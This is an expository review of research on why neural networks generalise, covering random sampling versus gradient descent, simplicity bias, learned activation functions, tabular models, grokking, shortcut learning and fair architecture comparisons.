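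Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, whose untrained outputs look like white noise. Chiang's result held when they changed the loss function, but not when they used this network. Networks found by random sampling therefore generalise only if the architecture already favours suitable functions.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks. They considered a learner that picks uniformly among all weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit *n* training examples. If a small network of width *w* and depth *d* can reproduce the target function, then a random network of width *W* and depth *D* that fits the data has, with high probability, an error of at most about

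$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The reason is that a large network can contain the small one in very many ways. Copy the small network into *w* of the *W* units in each layer, and keep the connections from the other units into the copy close to zero. This constrains about *wW* weights per layer and leaves the rest, nearly *W*² of them, free to take any value. Simple targets therefore fill much more of the weight space than complex ones.

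With *W* = 1,000, *D* = 10, *w* = 10 and *d* = 3, the numerator is 300,000, while the network has about ten million weights. The guarantee is much weaker for noisy data. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly *W*ε for networks whose depth grows with the data. At a width of 1,000, it is therefore informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

### What gradient descent adds

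Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated Chiang's comparison and found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. For each method, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly classified 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method and distribution of weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling, weights between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
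| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 (as in Chiang's study) | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard starting weights, scaled to the size of each layer | 96.3% |

Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is tiny, the gradients almost vanish and SGD practically stops. With smaller starting weights, SGD continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training images. Smaller weights do not help random sampling, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network changes none of its classifications. The prior over functions was therefore the same in the second and third rows, and the difference of nearly 13 points came from training alone.

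Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that random sampling had found and that already fitted the data. Further training almost always improved test accuracy. Widening the networks raised SGD's accuracy but hardly changed that of random sampling, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Extra depth made random sampling worse and made SGD either worse or no different. They attributed the effect of depth to the architecture, but only for training sets of up to about 30 images, since deeper networks often do better with more data.

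Training can even be the only source of generalisation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model that reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. The table has a simple structure (low rank), and the model writes it as a product of several matrices. As the matrices get wider, Guess and Check deteriorates until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the measurements. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well in such cases. As more matrices are multiplied together, however, Guess and Check improves until it is perfect, at least without activation functions and with suitable rescaling.

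This result comes from a different kind of test than the success of infinitely wide networks on MNIST, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Alexander and colleagues measured error only on inputs at right angles to every training input, which a wide random network treats as unrelated to the training data, whereas new MNIST digits resemble the training digits. Depth also had the opposite effect to the one Peleg and Hein found, so there is no general rule that depth helps or harms random sampling.

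### Does the advantage shrink with more data?

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images in their main comparison, while Mingard and colleagues used 10,000. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* describes experiments with training sets between these sizes, on networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to −1 or 1. Guess and Check would have taken far too long, so the researchers used an algorithm from physics, whose longest run took 645 hours. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and records the training and test accuracy of each network it reaches. The more often it has visited a combination of accuracies, the less likely it is to return there, and the size of this correction eventually shows how many networks have each combination.

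For the smallest network, the table compares the average test accuracy after gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the data.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | FashionMNIST, random | FashionMNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

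On MNIST, gradient descent's lead over random sampling fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. The researchers concluded that training matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's influence becomes clearer with more data. This would reconcile the earlier studies, but the MNIST trend reverses when measured by the ratio of errors. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On FashionMNIST the ratio did fall, from 1.7 to 1.4. Extrapolating from 600 images to the size of ordinary training sets is therefore risky.

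Evidence from larger networks is still indirect. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the probability that random weights would give almost the same predictions as a trained Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. This measures how much of the weight space one trained model occupies, but settling the dispute would also require knowing the typical test performance of the other weight settings that fit the training text equally well.

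### Simple statistics first

Training also affects the preference for simple functions, because networks do not learn everything at once. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained modern image networks on ordinary photographs and tested them at intervals on altered ones. For example, they made the smallest changes to pictures of trucks that would give them the same average pixel values, and the same correlations between pairs of pixels, as pictures of birds. A person may still see a truck in such a picture.

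Early in training, networks often assigned the altered CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics the images had been given. One convolutional design did this for more than 40% of them after about 1,000 of 65,000 steps. The share later fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing, as the networks came to rely on more complex patterns. Networks of different sizes followed nearly the same course.

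Language models behaved similarly at first. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' predictions of this text improved for the first 64 to 256 steps, then got worse until about step 1,000. They then became better than before, apparently because the models had learned to infer a passage's statistics from its earlier tokens. The smaller models' predictions later got worse again. The random seed made very little difference.

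A network that stops training early will have learned a simpler function than the same network trained for longer. But this does not prove that SGD is the source of the simplicity, because the architecture determines how each weight affects the output, and hence which patterns gradient descent can learn quickly.

### Optimisers that lead to different functions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from those an optimiser can reach. They argue that choosing a model only by what its architecture can represent can be misleading. In one experiment, they trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in succession, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and Shampoo, which also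 takes account of how weights affect one another. They started every optimiser from identical weights and tuned each one's settings separately.

Networks trained with Shampoo had the best final average accuracy on the three tasks because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their internal representations also varied in fewer directions. Pascanu and colleagues think that this compactness reduces interference between tasks. A result in *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) makes this explanation less certain. Networks that had learned modular arithmetic then had to memorise noisy data. Those trained with AdamW fell to about 75% accuracy on the original task, while networks sampled according to volume stayed at about 95%. The more robust networks in this study had weight matrices that used more directions. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, but both show that networks with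 similar test accuracy can differ in what they retain.

The line between architecture and optimiser is also partly a matter of bookkeeping. Suppose an engineer replaces a positive weight θ by φ² and trains φ with gradient descent. If *g* is the gradient with respect to θ and η the learning rate, a small step changes φ by −2ηφ*g*, and therefore changes θ by about

$$\Delta\theta \approx 2\varphi\,\Delta\varphi = -4\eta\,\theta\,g$$

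An optimiser that multiplies each ordinary update by 4θ has the same effect on the unmodified network. In both cases, weights near zero hardly move, so training tends to leave many of them there. Pascanu and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that engineers can build a preference for sparse solutions into either the architecture or the optimiser.

### Two questions, and a remaining disagreement

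Much of the dispute comes from the difference between asking why networks generalise at all and why some generalise better than others. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, guessing would give an error of 50%, random sampling gave 17.2% and well-initialised SGD gave 3.7%. With 600 MNIST images in ten classes, the corresponding errors for the network in the table above were 90%, 25% and 11.5%. In both cases the architecture was enough to beat chance by a wide margin, and training more than halved the remaining error.

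In 2020, Mingard and colleagues claimed only that the architecture explains why networks generalise at all. Chiang's stronger claim, that the optimiser matters little, did not hold when Peleg and Hein corrected the starting weights. In wide matrix factorisation, however, training is needed even to beat chance, and researchers still disagree about how much training contributes in large networks with plenty of data.

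### Training choices in a fair comparison

Comparisons of architectures usually concern the second question, where training has the most influence. Mingard and colleagues found that adding max-pooling (keeping only the largest value in each small patch) to a convolutional network reduced its average error on FashionMNIST from 2.25% to 1.96%. In a fully connected network on MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The datasets differ, but a change of batch size can affect error more than a change of architecture does.

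These choices also interact. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 brought the error back down to 2.14%, about the same as at batch size 128. With squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, larger batches improved generalisation. A comparison therefore has to specify the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, loss function, distribution of starting weights, number of training examples and stopping rule.

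Using identical training settings for two architectures is not always fair. Chiang's study used the same range of starting weights, −1 to 1, for random sampling and SGD, but that range handicapped only SGD. A learning rate that suits one architecture may also suit another poorly. It is usually fairer to give each architecture the same tuning effort, choose its settings on data outside the test set, and repeat the comparison with a second optimiser. If the ranking changes, the result depends on both the architecture and the optimiser.

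## On which kinds of data does a preference for simple functions help, and on which does it hurt?

The activation function strongly influences a network's preference for simplicity, so researchers can vary it to find out how much complexity suits a dataset. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design a new activation function for each dataset, then compared networks using it with ReLU networks. If the best activation function is close to ReLU, the usual preference for simple functions suits the data. If a very different one does much better, and networks using it compute more complex functions, the usual preference was probably limiting the ReLU networks' performance.

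### Designing an activation function for a dataset

Teney and colleagues defined each activation function by its height at about 50 evenly spaced points, typically between −5 and 5, and joined the points with straight lines. The resulting curve can take the shape of ReLU, a smooth bend, a wave or a jagged line.

The algorithm's inner loop trains a randomly initialised network on part of the training data while the curve stays fixed. The outer loop measures the network's loss on a held-out part and adjusts the heights to reduce it. Each round uses different starting weights and a different split of the data, so the curve cannot depend on one network that happened to do well. The researchers ran the search several times, kept the curve that did best on validation data, froze it and trained new networks with it in the ordinary way. They used small fully connected networks because these have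 few other preferences built in.

The complexity of a trained network's function was measured by its total variation, which is how much the function fluctuates, not how long a program it needs. The network's output was recorded at 100 points along a straight line between two training examples with different labels. The straight line between the first and last outputs was then subtracted, and the sizes of the remaining changes from point to point were added up. A steady rise from 0 to 1 scores zero, while outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 score about 2.7. The total variation is the average score over 200 such paths.

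### Photographs with class labels and with numbers

On four image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN), the new activation functions hardly improved classification, and more complex networks were not more accurate. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, an already widely used smooth version of ReLU. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like curves that looked nothing like ReLU but worked about as well.

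Teney and colleagues then gave the networks the same images but asked for the class number as a single output, which they rounded to the nearest class. Predicting a number in this way is called regression. The learned functions now helped on all four datasets, as these results for networks with four hidden layers show:

| Dataset | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with a function learned on that dataset |
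|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| SVHN | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.1% | 22.6% |

These gains are unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test on FashionMNIST using a network with one hidden layer, the learned function raised average accuracy over ten random seeds from 53.1% to 57.2%, with a standard deviation between seeds of about half a percentage point. A function tuned on the training loss instead of the held-out loss still reached 56.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the held-out data.

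In regression, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, which supports the view that ReLU's preference for simplicity was part of the problem. But the task is artificial because it treats class labels as quantities. CIFAR-10 numbers cars 1 and trucks 9, so a network that cannot distinguish them minimises its expected squared error by predicting 5, the label for dogs. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the numbering and the error measure. On SVHN, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even at the same complexity, so the learned activation functions must have changed something besides complexity.

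The learned activation functions did not transfer reliably either. The one learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST regression from 76.7% to 57.6%, and one learned on all four datasets together improved on ReLU by only 0.4 points on average.

### Tables

The columns of a table may have nothing in common, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can also change the answer abruptly. Decision trees work well on such data because each split compares a single column with a threshold.

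In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux examined why tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on typical tabular data. Teney and colleagues tested their own method on 16 classification datasets from that study. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and so did a tanh function with a tuned multiplier on its input. The best networks, which sometimes beat the trees, applied a separate learned function to each column before the first layer. These networks' outputs changed sharply at particular values of single columns, much as a tree's do.

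However, not all tables need complex functions. Accuracy peaked at a different level of complexity on each dataset, and on some a low level was best and ReLU networks did quite well. The separate functions also both allowed abrupt changes and let the network treat each column differently, so their success cannot show how much complexity alone contributed.

Neural networks have since overtaken boosted trees on many tables using a different approach. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) found that boosted trees were still strong contenders, but that neural networks had caught up when given enough time for tuning and for combining several models. On smaller datasets, models pretrained on other tables did best. The best known of these is TabPFN, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models). According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation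 models* (2026), TabPFN's developers pretrained it on a large collection of artificial tables generated from random models of cause and effect. The user supplies labelled rows along with the new ones, and TabPFN predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

*Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 methods on 142 datasets. Pretrained models were significantly better than all the others on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another fifth, but did clearly worse on 42. They were more likely to struggle when a dataset had more than 100,000 training rows or when the test used groups absent from the training data, such as patients from a new hospital. Several of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, although they also helped develop some of its rivals.

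A newer version has narrowed these gaps. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the model's strongest variant beat RealMLP, the best method without pretraining on both benchmarks, in 96% of comparisons on TabArena and 79% on the benchmark from *Beyond IID*. RealMLP is a fully connected network, not a boosted tree. Carefully tuned fully connected networks still led on large tables, on new groups and on predictions about later periods.

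Boosted trees remain competitive on some datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) used eight medical datasets. On diabetes data, the previous version of TabPFN scored 0.842 and the boosted-tree program XGBoost scored 0.828. On MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records, XGBoost scored higher, 0.819 to 0.792.

The old rule that neural networks are bad at tables therefore applied only to networks with an unsuitable inductive bias. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) argues that trees and transformers pretrained on artificial tables both have biases that suit sparse, nonlinear interactions between columns. TabPFN, one such transformer, presumably gets much of that bias from the artificial tables. The benchmarks measure how well each method predicts but not how complex its functions are, so they don't show whether TabPFN succeeds by favouring more complex functions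 than a ReLU network does.

### Modular arithmetic and grokking

Some networks fit their training data early but generalise only after many more training steps, a delay called grokking. Researchers typically see it on small algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 27. This task has 729 possible input pairs, and Teney and colleagues trained on 80% of them.

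The answers repeat, since 3 and 30 both leave a remainder of 3. A network that favours gradual change is poorly suited to this pattern, but a sine wave that repeats every 27 steps fits it because the wave has the same height at 3 and at 30. The search found an activation function that looked like a sine wave, and its frequency varied with the version of the task. Networks using this function learned the task about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the delay essentially disappeared.

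The researchers repeated the experiment on 22 algorithmic tasks. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for networks that used a single activation function learned on all the tasks together. This is good evidence that grokking can come from a mismatch between the task and the architecture's preferences. Some networks with learned functions generalised early but lost accuracy with further training, while ReLU networks that had grokked a task kept their accuracy, and this difference remains unexplained.

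Modular addition and parity are simple in the sense that very short programs can compute them. ReLU networks' preference for functions with little variation hurts them on both tasks, though a preference for short programs would have helped.

### Easy features that hide better ones

Photographs of water birds usually show water, so a network can learn to recognise water and then misclassify a duck on grass. Relying on an easy but unreliable feature in this way is called shortcut learning. A preference for simple functions encourages it whenever the unreliable feature is simpler than the reliable one.

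Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks can ignore every feature except the simplest. In one of their artificial datasets, each example had 50 features, and any one of them was enough to determine the class. For the easy feature, a single threshold separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four thresholds. (The researchers also rotated the data, so that no single input number matched a feature.)

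Researchers tested what a trained network relied on by shuffling a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the easy feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others together made no difference. The result was the same with 249 hard features. Networks could learn the hard features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the easy one.

Ignoring the hard features makes a network fragile, because a small change to the easy feature can then change its answer, no matter how many other features still indicate the original one. If a classifier combined all *d* features, an attacker would have to alter many of them to change its answer, and the size of the necessary change would grow with the square root of *d*.

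Shah and colleagues saw the same behaviour with images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, even though one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digits.

A preference for simple functions can also raise error on test data from the same source as the training data. The researchers made the easy feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy, while each hard feature allowed 100%. The networks kept using only the easy feature and got 94% to 95% of test examples right. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

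A different activation function can change which feature a network relies on. Teney and colleagues used similar collages with all ten classes of digits and photographs. The ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph matched the label. Networks with an activation function learned for the photographs used the photographs more. Learning this function required validation images in which only the photograph was informative, so the researchers had to know in advance which feature they wanted. With enough training, these networks also went back to relying mainly on the digits.

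### When more data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which feature a network will use. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of *N* images they already have, in as few bits as possible. One can first send a model that predicts the labels and then only the corrections it needs:

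$$\text{total length} = L + N\,\ell$$

*L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and ℓ is the average number of bits per label that the model leaves to be sent. A simple model has a small *L* and a complex but more accurate one has a small ℓ. The complex model gives the shorter message once *N* exceeds

$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}}$$

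Suppose a simple model takes 100 bits to describe and a further 0.5 bits to encode each label, while a complex model takes 1,000 bits and 0.2 bits per label. The complex model gives the shorter total description when there are more than 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples.

This formula explains the results with artificial features. If an easy feature and a hard one are equally accurate, the hard one saves no bits per label, so no amount of data makes it worthwhile. If the easy feature is uninformative for a tenth of the examples, each of those labels takes one bit to encode, so a perfect feature saves an average of 0.1 bits per label. Each additional bit in the model's description then needs ten more examples to justify it.

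Marty and colleagues tested their account on small fully connected networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one experiment, the colour of the digit matched the correct answer in about three-quarters of the training images. With few examples, the networks relied on colour, but with more they switched to the digit's shape, which made them more reliable.

In another experiment, more data made the networks less reliable. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network that used only the shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The images came from two groups, and red meant "5 or more" in one group and "less than 5" in the other. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of its group's 50 patterns. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell what the colour meant in each image, and so predict even the flipped labels. The networks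 used the shape when they had a moderate number of examples and switched to the patterns when they had many. A network that relies on memorised patterns can't tell what the colour means when an image contains a new pattern.

The researchers varied how reliable the features were and how many patterns there were, then compared the training set sizes at which the theory predicted networks would switch with the sizes at which they actually did. The correlation was 0.976, although real networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

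The test is less independent than it may appear, because the researchers estimated *L* by training the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative. They added up the extra loss the network incurred before it had fully learned that feature. A simple feature is therefore one that such networks learn from few examples, so the theory cannot be used to identify simple features without training a network. However, it does predict the outcome when features compete, using measurements of each feature alone.

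### Parity, more data and more training

The compression account assumes that training finds the best model for the available data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, shows that this can fail for transformers. Each example was a string of *d* bits, labelled with the parity of a hidden half. With 16 bits there are 12,870 possible halves, so fewer than 14 bits are enough to specify the rule, but the rule is hard for networks to learn.

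Fully connected networks behaved as the compression account predicts. They reliably learned the rule for strings of up to 16 bits with 8,000 training examples, and up to 22 bits with 80,000. The transformer also learned the rule for 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse when training stayed at 10,000 steps. The table shows its accuracy on 18-bit strings, where guessing gives 50%.

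| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, steps in proportion to data | Test accuracy, steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set in the same number of steps. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the rule perfectly from 80,000 examples. It had therefore failed at 10,000 steps because it needed more training, not because it was unable to learn the rule.

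Shortcuts made the task harder for both the fully connected network and the transformer. In another dataset, five short parity features each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and one longer feature always did. With 8,000 examples, both networks usually failed to use the longer feature when it was 10 bits or more. Training for 100,000 steps on an unlimited supply of new examples improved the fully connected network's accuracy. The transformer often did worse with the new examples and sometimes struggled to learn anything, probably because it could no longer memorise and found no simple feature that predicted the label well.

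### Noise in the inputs and in the labels

Errors in the inputs can make the wrong function the best predictor. Suppose a label is 1 only when three bits are all 1, and each recorded bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. When the recorded bits are 111, the chance that the true bits are all 1 is only 0.75³, or about 42%, so always predicting 0 is the best strategy on these data, although it is wrong for one in eight error-free inputs.

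In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on noisy bit strings and tested them on clean ones. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the output if flipped. A random function of *n* bits has an average sensitivity of *n*/2. They estimate that, for large *n*, if a fifth of the input bits are wrong, the best predictor for the noisy data has a sensitivity of only about 0.34*n*.

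The best predictor from noisy inputs can differ from the true function, but the two are the same for parity and for majority votes among an odd number of bits. On majority votes, the typical transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. On random functions of five to eight bits, transformers predicted noisy data almost as well as possible but generally failed on clean inputs.

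A simplicity bias is not needed to explain most of those failures, since any learner that minimises error on the noisy data will tend to learn the wrong function. Peters and colleagues therefore built a case in which the true function and a much simpler one predicted the noisy data almost equally well. Transformers learned the simpler one, whereas LSTMs overfitted and learned neither. With a term added to the loss to penalise low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the penalty had about the right strength. The penalty did not work when the simpler function predicted the noisy data much better than the true one did.

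Random label errors are less of a problem, because the true function is still the best predictor as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A preference for simple functions can then help a network ignore the errors. In Paren's experiments with noisy labels, fully connected networks often memorised the wrong labels. Transformers coped better with the noise but had more trouble with long parities.

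Paren attributes this difference to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the comparison did not control for model size or regularisation. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected network. Only the transformer was trained with weight decay and dropout, which can themselves discourage memorisation.

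## How do architectures compare across tasks when size, data and training are matched?

Paren's transformers were more robust to wrong labels, but the networks also differed in size and regularisation, so it is unclear whether architecture explains the result. A matched comparison is meant to settle such questions by holding stated factors equal. No comparison can hold every factor equal, because matching two architectures in one respect usually makes them differ in another.

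### What can be held equal

| Held equal | What may then differ |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | Operations per example, speed, width or depth |
| Training compute (total arithmetic operations) | Size, or number of training examples |
| Training examples | Training compute |
| Training settings | How well the settings suit each architecture |
| Tuning effort | The final settings |
| Random seed | Starting weights, if the architectures draw random numbers in a different order |

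The number of weights is the easiest factor to match. In a transformer, it grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so a deeper network of the same size has to be narrower. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) compares another kind of language model with transformers of equal size. At about 36.7 million weights, the one-layer transformer is 1,440 units wide and the twelve-layer one is 480. If the deeper network did better, the cause could be its depth or its narrower layers.

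Two networks with the same number of weights can need very different amounts of computation. A mixture-of-experts layer consists of several small networks, and each token passes through only some of them. If the experts together have as many weights as an ordinary layer, each token gets only a fraction of the usual computation, so matching the computation requires more weights in total, about four times as many in *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026). That study ran its experiment both ways, and the effect it was investigating was weaker but still present at equal computation.

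Layers that need almost the same amount of computation can run at different speeds. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) tests layers that learn their own activation functions. One version needs about 2.38 million operations per token, against 2.36 million for an ordinary layer, but such layers ran several times slower because nobody had written optimised code for them.

Training a language model with *N* weights on *T* tokens takes about 6*NT* operations. A budget of 10¹⁸ operations can therefore train 100 million weights on 1.7 billion tokens, or 200 million weights on half as many. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, points out that a larger model's lower loss on the same number of tokens is expected. Comparing the models' losses at the same compute is more informative.

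### Two architectures that change places

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times, which saves weights but not computation. The model in *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026) has seven distinct layers and runs the middle four three times, so each token passes through 15 layers. The study compared it with ordinary 15-layer transformers after training each model on 4.19 billion tokens of web text.

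| Model | Width | Weights (millions) | Operations per token (millions) | Test loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 1,024 | 136.2 | 545.5 | 3.195 |
| Ordinary, narrow | 768 | 136.0 | 328.9 | 3.239 |
| Ordinary, wide | 1,024 | 228.5 | 532.9 | 3.152 |

The looped model is 0.044 nats better than the ordinary model at equal size, but worse by the same amount at nearly equal computation per token. Each figure comes from one training run, but chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between looped and ordinary models in a similar comparison at width 768 had a standard deviation of only 0.0025 across three seeds.

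The table lists the operations needed to use the model, not to train it. Training the looped model took two passes over each batch, so it required about 3.2 times as much compute as training the narrow transformer and about twice as much as training the wide one. The study also matched estimated training compute instead of data, by giving earlier versions of the looped models half as many tokens as ordinary transformers of the same width. The looped models' loss was 0.096 to 0.144 nats higher, depending on the width.

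Someone short of memory might still choose the looped model. It has fewer weights than the wide transformer and stores 8 kibibytes per token it processes, while the ordinary models store 22.5 and 30. The right comparison depends on which resource is scarce. For a claim about generalisation, the amount of training data often matters most, and all three models in the table had the same amount.

### Curves instead of single points

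Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if it uses only one training budget. At width 768, the looped model's loss was higher than that of an ordinary transformer of equal width by 0.012 nats after 1.05 billion tokens, 0.021 after 2.10 billion and 0.031 after 4.19 billion. At width 1,024, the difference after 1.05 billion tokens was only 0.0002. A researcher who stopped at that point would have concluded that looping saves 40% of the weights without raising the loss.

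Looping can look much better when data are scarce and training repeats them. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that when models were trained with several passes over the data, the best number of loops increased with compute, and adding loops worked better than adding weights. At one point on the curve, another design needed 2.2 times as much compute to reach the looped model's loss.

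That study treats an architecture as a whole family of models, one for each compute budget. It fits training settings for each family separately, then fits a curve of loss against compute. If $C_A(\ell)$ is the compute that architecture *A* needs to reach loss ℓ, the compute multiplier of *B* over *A* is

$$\pi(\ell) = \frac{C_A(\ell)}{C_B(\ell)}$$

A multiplier of 2 means *A* needs twice as much compute as *B* to reach the same loss. The multiplier depends on ℓ, so it can be above 1 for small models and below 1 for large ones.

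Plotting loss against compute can reveal a coming change in ranking that no single test would. As a simplified example, suppose that at *C* times the smallest compute budget, the loss above the unavoidable minimum is $C^{-0.1}$ for architecture *A* and $2C^{-0.2}$ for *B*. At the smallest budget, *A*'s excess loss is half of *B*'s. At 100 times that budget, *A* is still ahead, 0.63 to 0.80. The curves meet where $C^{0.1} = 2$, at 1,024 times the smallest budget, and *B* is better beyond that. *A* would be ahead in every experiment up to 100 times the smallest budget, but the shrinking gap would suggest that *B* eventually overtakes it.

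*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for comparing architectures. Researchers train the new architecture and a baseline on the same data at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and compare the fitted loss curves. They then train versions with about a billion weights for much longer to see whether any advantage lasts. To test the method, Wang and colleagues fitted curves to two existing designs and used them to predict the loss of four larger runs, which used up to about ten times the largest budget. All four predictions were within 0.5% of the measured loss.

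They also found that comparing unfinished runs can give the wrong ranking. They kept the learning rate constant for most of each run and lowered it at the end. With a billion-weight model, runs with lower learning rates were ahead during the constant phase, but a run with a higher rate had the lowest loss after its rate was lowered. If two architectures are at different stages of this schedule, or if one benefits more from the final phase, a comparison before the end is weak evidence about the finished models.

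Tuning each architecture equally takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used about 1.6 × 10²² operations to find good settings for one model with a billion weights, roughly 11 times as many as a single complete training run. They tuned a model based on Qwen3.5 and then reused its settings, without further tuning, for one based on OLMo3. After the first stage of training, the loss was 2.488 for the Qwen3.5-based model and 2.537 for the OLMo3-based one. Among the 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size that they tried for the first model, the loss varied from 2.488 to 2.512, so tuning alone could produce a difference about half as large as the one between the architectures. Wang and colleagues rightly offer the two models as baselines for later work and do not rank them.

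### Starting weights, seeds and entangled changes

Using the same random seed for two architectures does not guarantee that they start with the same weights. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a research programme that an AI system ran. The system compared two ways of using a small amount of text: repeating it and adding short restatements of it. To test whether the benefit of restatement depended on the architecture, it used a model with and without certain position-related terms in its attention layers (the layers that let each token draw on other tokens). The difference between the benefit with those terms and the benefit without them is called an interaction.

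Both versions used the same seed, but the programs drew random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 blocks of weights that the versions had in common started with different values. When the system copied the shared starting weights from one version to the other, the estimated interaction changed from −0.69 to +0.07, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The apparent dependence on architecture had come from the different starting weights. The version without the position-related terms still performed worse overall.

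Copying the weights removes one source of noise, but a particular set of starting weights may happen to suit one architecture better. Abu Ayyash (2026), in *Three-Phase Transformer*, tested a transformer that divides the values passing between its layers into equal groups and then normalises and rotates each group separately. In a first comparison with 123 million weights, the version with three groups had a lower perplexity than the version with one. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) Its lead held at all 30 checkpoints during training. Abu Ayyash then repeated the comparison with two more seeds:

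| Seed | Perplexity, three groups | Perplexity, one group |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (first comparison) | 16.06 | 16.17 |
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 |
| Mean | 16.17 | 16.09 |

The version with one group is now ahead by an average of 0.08, with a standard error of 0.09, so there is no evidence that either version is better. Of the three seeds, seed 42 gave one version its best result and the other its worst. The first result looked more secure than it was because its 30 checkpoints all came from the same pair of runs, and an advantage early in a run tends to persist.

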